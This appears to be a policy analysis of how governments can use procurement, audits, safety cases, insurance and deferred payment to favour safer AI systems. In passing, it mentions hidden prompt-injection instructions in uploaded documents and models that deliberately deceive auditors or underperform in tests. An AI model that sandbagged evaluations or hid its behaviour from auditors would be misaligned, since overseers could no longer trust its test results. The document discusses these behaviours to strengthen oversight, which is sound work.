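The Trump administration has tried voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It contained no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First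 Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that by 31 December each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

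The accord could cover more of a company's conduct than a purchasing rule does, because an auditor of internal controls might examine how a developer uses its own models before release. But a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, and each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Four weeks is also a short time to find a qualified auditor. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

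Government access to models before release can help address misuse by the public, which a purchasing agency has little reason to test for. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Its testers could find that a model helps with a dangerous task while the developer still has time to fix the problem. But an agreement to test does not by itself let officials stop a release. That power has to come from legislation or regulation, such as export controls.

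Legislation can combine testing with penalties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would forbid companies to deploy an advanced AI system unless they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that broke the rule would owe at least $1 million a day, even if it had no government customers. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

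Laws also have weaknesses. The bill defines an advanced system mainly as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that found a more efficient training method could build an equally dangerous model below that threshold. Congress would have to amend the law to cover it, whereas GSA could rewrite a contract clause in a few months.

Penalties can also be too small. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. They must also summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, which no federal purchasing rule requires. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

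A state law is not necessarily secure either. President Trump ordered his administration to list "onerous" state AI laws that it might challenge in court, but Axios reported in March 2026 that the deadline had passed without a list.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Penalty | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's AI clause | Vendors selling AI under GSA contracts | Suspension, termination or a claim for breach | GSA withdraws it |
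| White House accord | Six companies | None | A company stops complying |
| 2024 testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | None | Either side withdraws |
| California's law | The largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation | Repeal, a court ruling or a federal law that overrides it |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Developers of models above a computing threshold | At least $1 million a day, if it passes | It lapses in January 2027 unless Congress acts |

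## Which ways of buying would favour safer systems?

An agency can change how it runs its tenders without a new law. Researchers and officials have suggested several ways to reward safety. Some help the agency identify safer systems before it signs a contract, and others give the vendor a reason to keep the system safe afterwards.

### One tender under two designs

Suppose the benefits agency wants a chatbot secure enough not to disclose one claimant's file to another. It tests this by trying 100 times to extract a file and counting how many attempts the chatbot blocks. Three vendors bid.

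| Vendor | Price | Attacks blocked, according to the vendor | Attacks blocked in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | $1.00 million | 95 | 60 |
| D | $1.05 million | 85 | 82 |
| E | $1.15 million | 96 | 96 |

In the first design, safety counts for 20% of the score and price for 80%. The agency accepts the vendors' own safety figures, and it scores price by dividing the lowest bid by each vendor's bid. C gets 99 points, D gets 93.2 and E gets 88.8, so the agency buys C's chatbot, which is the easiest to attack. C could have got its safety figure without lying, by testing its chatbot only against easy attacks.

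Some real rules also rely on vendors' own claims, as would the certifications planned under the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026). An article in Lawfare criticised the White House's guidance on buying language models because it lets vendors evaluate their own performance.

If the agency put the audited figures into the same formula, D would win, but only by 92.6 points to C's 92.0.

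In the second design, the agency rejects any chatbot that blocks fewer than 80 attacks in the audit, then buys the cheapest of the rest. This rules out C, and D wins. The agency pays $50,000 more than in the first design and gets a chatbot that blocks 82 attacks instead of 60.

E gains nothing by blocking 96 attacks. If blocking only 80 would save it $120,000, it could bid $1.03 million and beat D, so it has good reason to do that next time. D also has a reason to trim its safeguards, and after a few tenders every chatbot on offer may block about 80 attacks.

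The agency could keep the threshold and give a price credit for exceeding it. If it credits $10,000 for each blocked attack above 80, D's bid counts as $1.03 million and E's as $0.99 million, so E wins. Any credit above about $7,100 per attack has the same result.

A credit like this needs auditors who measure how far a system exceeds the minimum. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of a state bill would have set standards for AI auditors covering both legal compliance and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), covers only audits that check what a company has done to comply with state law.

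### What an audit can find

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments require independent audits before they buy AI, especially for health and defence. The tender would specify which risks the audit must cover, how thorough it must be, and what accreditation the auditor needs. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test or insure AI, which could gain business from such a rule.

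The paper describes four levels of thoroughness:

- **Level 1** takes a few weeks. Auditors mostly test one system from the outside and rely heavily on what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not deliberate concealment.
- **Level 2** takes months. Auditors read internal documents, interview staff, repeat some of the company's own tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.
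- **Levels 3 and 4** involve continuous access and aim to detect deliberate deception. Neither was feasible in January 2026, and the paper's most hopeful dates for them were early and late 2027.

A level 1 audit would probably reveal the weakness of Vendor C's chatbot, because ordinary attacks succeed against it 40% of the time. The audit would provide much weaker evidence about whether a chatbot stays within its intended bounds in untested situations. A level 2 audit would look for some of the harder problems, such as a model that deliberately underperforms in tests.

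A vendor could satisfy the condition with an audit that covers the wrong version of a system or too narrow a subject. Brundage and colleagues point out that a version made for one customer, such as a government agency, may have different guardrails. An audit of the public version of Claude, for example, would be poor evidence about Claude Gov. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow subject for a broader endorsement. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, but the warning is sound. A tender should therefore name the version and the risks that the audit must cover.

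An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want certificates to lapse when the system changes significantly. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes quarterly retesting. Even then, a benefits chatbot that answers 200,000 questions a year could give 50,000 answers between tests.

Officials can also undermine an audit requirement. An official who favours a particular vendor could wait for the audit results and set the threshold just below that vendor's score, so the agency should publish the threshold before it sees the results.

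### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, each of which had to hire a private auditor to measure its pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits under this system falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. This happened even though auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost.

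The researchers ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A separate team repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. These changes made false reports of compliance 80% less likely. The factories in this half also polluted less, with the largest reductions among the dirtiest.

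Some auditors worked for factories in both halves of the experiment, and they reported more truthfully on those under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from better auditors. The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not tell which mattered most.

A second team could repeat 100 attacks on a chatbot much as it could repeat a pollution reading. An auditor's judgment about whether a company's managers take safety seriously would be harder to repeat. The Gujarat regulator also punished the worst polluters, so an accurate report had consequences. An AI audit would need consequences too, such as the company losing the tender.

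Current American arrangements for AI audits look more like Gujarat's old system. California's law lets an auditor take payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues consider this condition necessary but not sufficient, because an auditor may still soften its findings to get more work. Desai notes that the White House accord with six AI companies does not define who may audit them or what independence requires. The accord also sets no deadline for finishing the audits, according to Stan.

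A purchasing agency could do better by choosing the auditor itself, paying it from a fund that all bidders contribute to, and having another auditor repeat some of the tests. The main obstacle is a shortage of independent experts. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for specialised organisations that test the most advanced AI, and many experts own shares in the companies they would examine.

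New state laws may provide audits that agencies could reuse. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Illinois now requires annual independent audits of the major developers. California does not require them, but the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the state until 1 May 2027 to publish criteria for approving expert auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports that in November state officials recommended compulsory independent testing throughout training and deployment. Making such testing compulsory would need a further law.

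### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. In a 2024 course project, Nicolai proposed using safety cases for AI purchases. The vendor's task would be to answer the question "How do you know that your system is safe enough?"

The benefits chatbot's vendor might claim that no claimant can see another's file, and support this with three narrower claims. The first is that the chatbot can open only the file of the person who has logged in, and the vendor supplies the access settings as evidence. The second is that a filter blocks most hidden instructions in uploaded documents, with an attack test as evidence. The third is that staff can shut the chatbot down within an hour of a leak, as they did in a drill.

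A safety case is more useful than a checklist because it shows how the safeguards depend on each other. If the access settings work, a filter that misses 18 attacks in 100 may be acceptable. If the agency later lets caseworkers use the chatbot to search every file, the first claim is no longer true and the vendor has to make a new case. Safety cases may be especially useful for showing that a system stays within its intended bounds, which no single test can establish.

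A vendor writing a safety case knows what conclusion it wants to reach, and can leave out awkward evidence. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009 found that it had missed serious dangers. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

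Without expert help, a city official with no technical training would judge a vendor's safety case by how well it is written. An agency therefore needs someone to look for flaws in the vendor's argument. In a level 2 audit, auditors would see the full safety case and check most or all of it.

### Insurance

Insurance can give a vendor a reason to test its system even if the vendor could not pay for all the harm the system might cause. Suppose a vendor has $5 million in assets, and a failure of its chatbot would cause $20 million of harm. Testing costs $500,000 a year and reduces the chance of failure from 5% to 1%. Without insurance, the vendor can lose at most $5 million, so testing lowers its expected loss by only $200,000 and the vendor skips the tests. If it must insure against the full $20 million, and the insurer charges the expected cost of claims, testing cuts the premium from $1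 million to $200,000, a saving that exceeds the cost of the tests.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that government contracts require AI developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, so a general requirement to be insured might achieve little. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is best suited to risks from using AI systems, and less suited to the very uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models.

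The premium gives the vendor a reason to test only if the insurer can tell whether the vendor has tested, which is the same problem the agency had. An insurer has more reason than an agency to pay for that expertise, because it pays the claims. But it will ignore harms that seldom lead to claims. Someone wrongly refused $400 in benefits is unlikely to sue, so insurance would do more for security than for reliability. A vendor could also buy a policy with a low limit or broad exclusions, and a busy official might check only that a certificate exists.

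### Ratings that count incidents

Acea's supplier ratings in Rome are good evidence that suppliers take more care when their record affects future work. An agency could rate AI vendors by the number of leaks, unauthorised actions and wrong decisions per 100,000 uses. But it would often depend on the vendor to report what went wrong, whereas Acea sent its own inspectors.

Simply counting reported incidents could reward vendors for hiding them. Suppose one vendor has 10 incidents and reports them all, while another has 20 and reports 4. The second vendor appears safer. The agency could instead give one penalty point for each incident the vendor reports promptly and five for each one somebody else discovers. The first vendor would get 10 points. The second would get 4, plus 5 for each hidden incident that others discover, so it would do worse than the first if they discovered just two of the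 16 it hid.

This works only if claimants and caseworkers can easily report problems and officials record them. An official who chose the vendor may not want to advertise its failures, and a bad rating can lead to a long dispute, so having a different office assign the penalty points would help. The rating should also consider how quickly the vendor fixes faults, because last year's incident count may be for a model the vendor no longer uses.

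### Payment held back

Construction clients often withhold part of a builder's payment until the building is finished and the builder has fixed any defects. An agency could do the same with a chatbot, paying the last part of the price only if the chatbot performs as well after a year as it did in the tender.

Suppose the contract is worth $1.3 million and the agency holds back 15%, or $195,000. The vendor could save $150,000 by switching to a cheaper model. If the year-end test is certain to catch the decline in accuracy, the vendor would lose more than it saved, so it keeps the better model. If the test has a 50% chance of catching it, the expected loss is only $97,500, so the vendor switches. To prevent that, the agency would have to hold back more than $300,000, about 23% of the price.

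Federal guidance already links payment to some of a vendor's duties. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* says agencies should identify which transparency requirements are "material to eligibility and payment". Those requirements mostly concern documents, but an agency could also tie eligibility and payment to test results.

Deferred payment works well for reliability, which an agency can measure again after a year. It works less well for security, because a year without a known leak may mean only that nobody noticed one, and the vendor has a reason not to report leaks. Waiting for the money is also harder for a small company than for a large one. A small company that borrows $195,000 at 12% interest to cover a one-year wait would pay $23,400 in interest.

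### Buying and testing together

A city that spends $50,000 on a chatbot can't justify a $60,000 audit of it. If 40 cities buy the same chatbot and share the audit, each pays $1,500. A vendor that refuses to be audited then loses 40 customers instead of one.

Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, recommends joint purchasing after running nearly 30 AI trials for the city of San Antonio. When the city added its own responsible-AI requirements to its purchases, it found it lacked the market power to make them work. American governments already buy office supplies and cloud services through joint contracts. The GovAI Coalition has begun drafting shared contract terms for AI and looking for products its members could buy together, though Royall calls these "modest" first steps.

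San Antonio's trials also show a limit of shared testing. Systems trained to classify images on closed campuses in the Midwest often failed on the city's streets. A joint audit could show that a chatbot resists attacks, but each city would still need to test it on questions about its own services.

Royall expects joint contracts to help smaller vendors, because a vendor could enter many markets by meeting one standard. That may be true of a catalogue with several approved vendors. But if the cities choose a single winner, they may prefer a large company that can serve all of them, and the losing vendors may leave the market. A flaw in the winner's system could then expose residents' files in 40 cities.

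### Fewer bidders and older systems

Any requirement that costs money before the award will discourage some vendors. Suppose a small fourth vendor, F, could join the earlier tender with a chatbot that costs $0.98 million and blocks 90 attacks. F would make a profit of $150,000 if it won, but it has a one-in-four chance of winning and must first pay $60,000 for an audit. Its expected profit of $37,500 does not cover the audit, so it stays out, and the agency buys D's chatbot, which is more expensive and less secure. A large vendor can spread the cost of one audit across bids to dozens of agencies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small startups might decide not to launch a product if they could not manage even a basic audit.

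The agency can avoid much of this by opening the bids before any audit. It pays for an audit of the cheapest chatbot, buys that one if it passes, and moves to the next cheapest if it fails. In this case it audits only F and spends $1.04 million in total, less than D's price. It could discourage hopeless bids by charging vendors that fail for the cost of their audits. The disadvantage is that each failure adds several weeks. This method also removes the reward for exceeding the threshold, unless the agency audits enough vendors to apply a price credit.

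Delay can be unsafe. An agency waiting for an approved system usually keeps using its old one, and some of its staff turn to unapproved chatbots. Approval can come late, as it did for Windows NT, and British government testers found that newer AI models can be much harder to attack. People who object to heavy purchasing conditions can reasonably argue that a strict process may leave an agency with a system that is easier to attack.

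The argument depends on the new system being safer, which is not always true. More capable models have sometimes done worse in tests of harmful behaviour. Whether the new system is safer also depends on what the agency uses now. Caseworkers who answer letters by hand make mistakes, but nobody can trick them into disclosing 1,000 files in an afternoon, as someone might with an AI system.

An agency can roughly compare the harm from waiting for an audit with the harm the audit might prevent. Suppose its old chatbot leaks 20 files a year and the new one would probably leak 5. Waiting four months for an audit then means five extra leaks. The wait is worthwhile if the audit has a one-in-ten chance of finding and fixing a flaw that would otherwise expose more than 50 files. That is plausible for a chatbot with access to every claimant's records, but not for one that only gives office opening hours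 and has no access to files. For urgent security fixes, the agency should let the vendor make the change first and repeat the tests afterwards.
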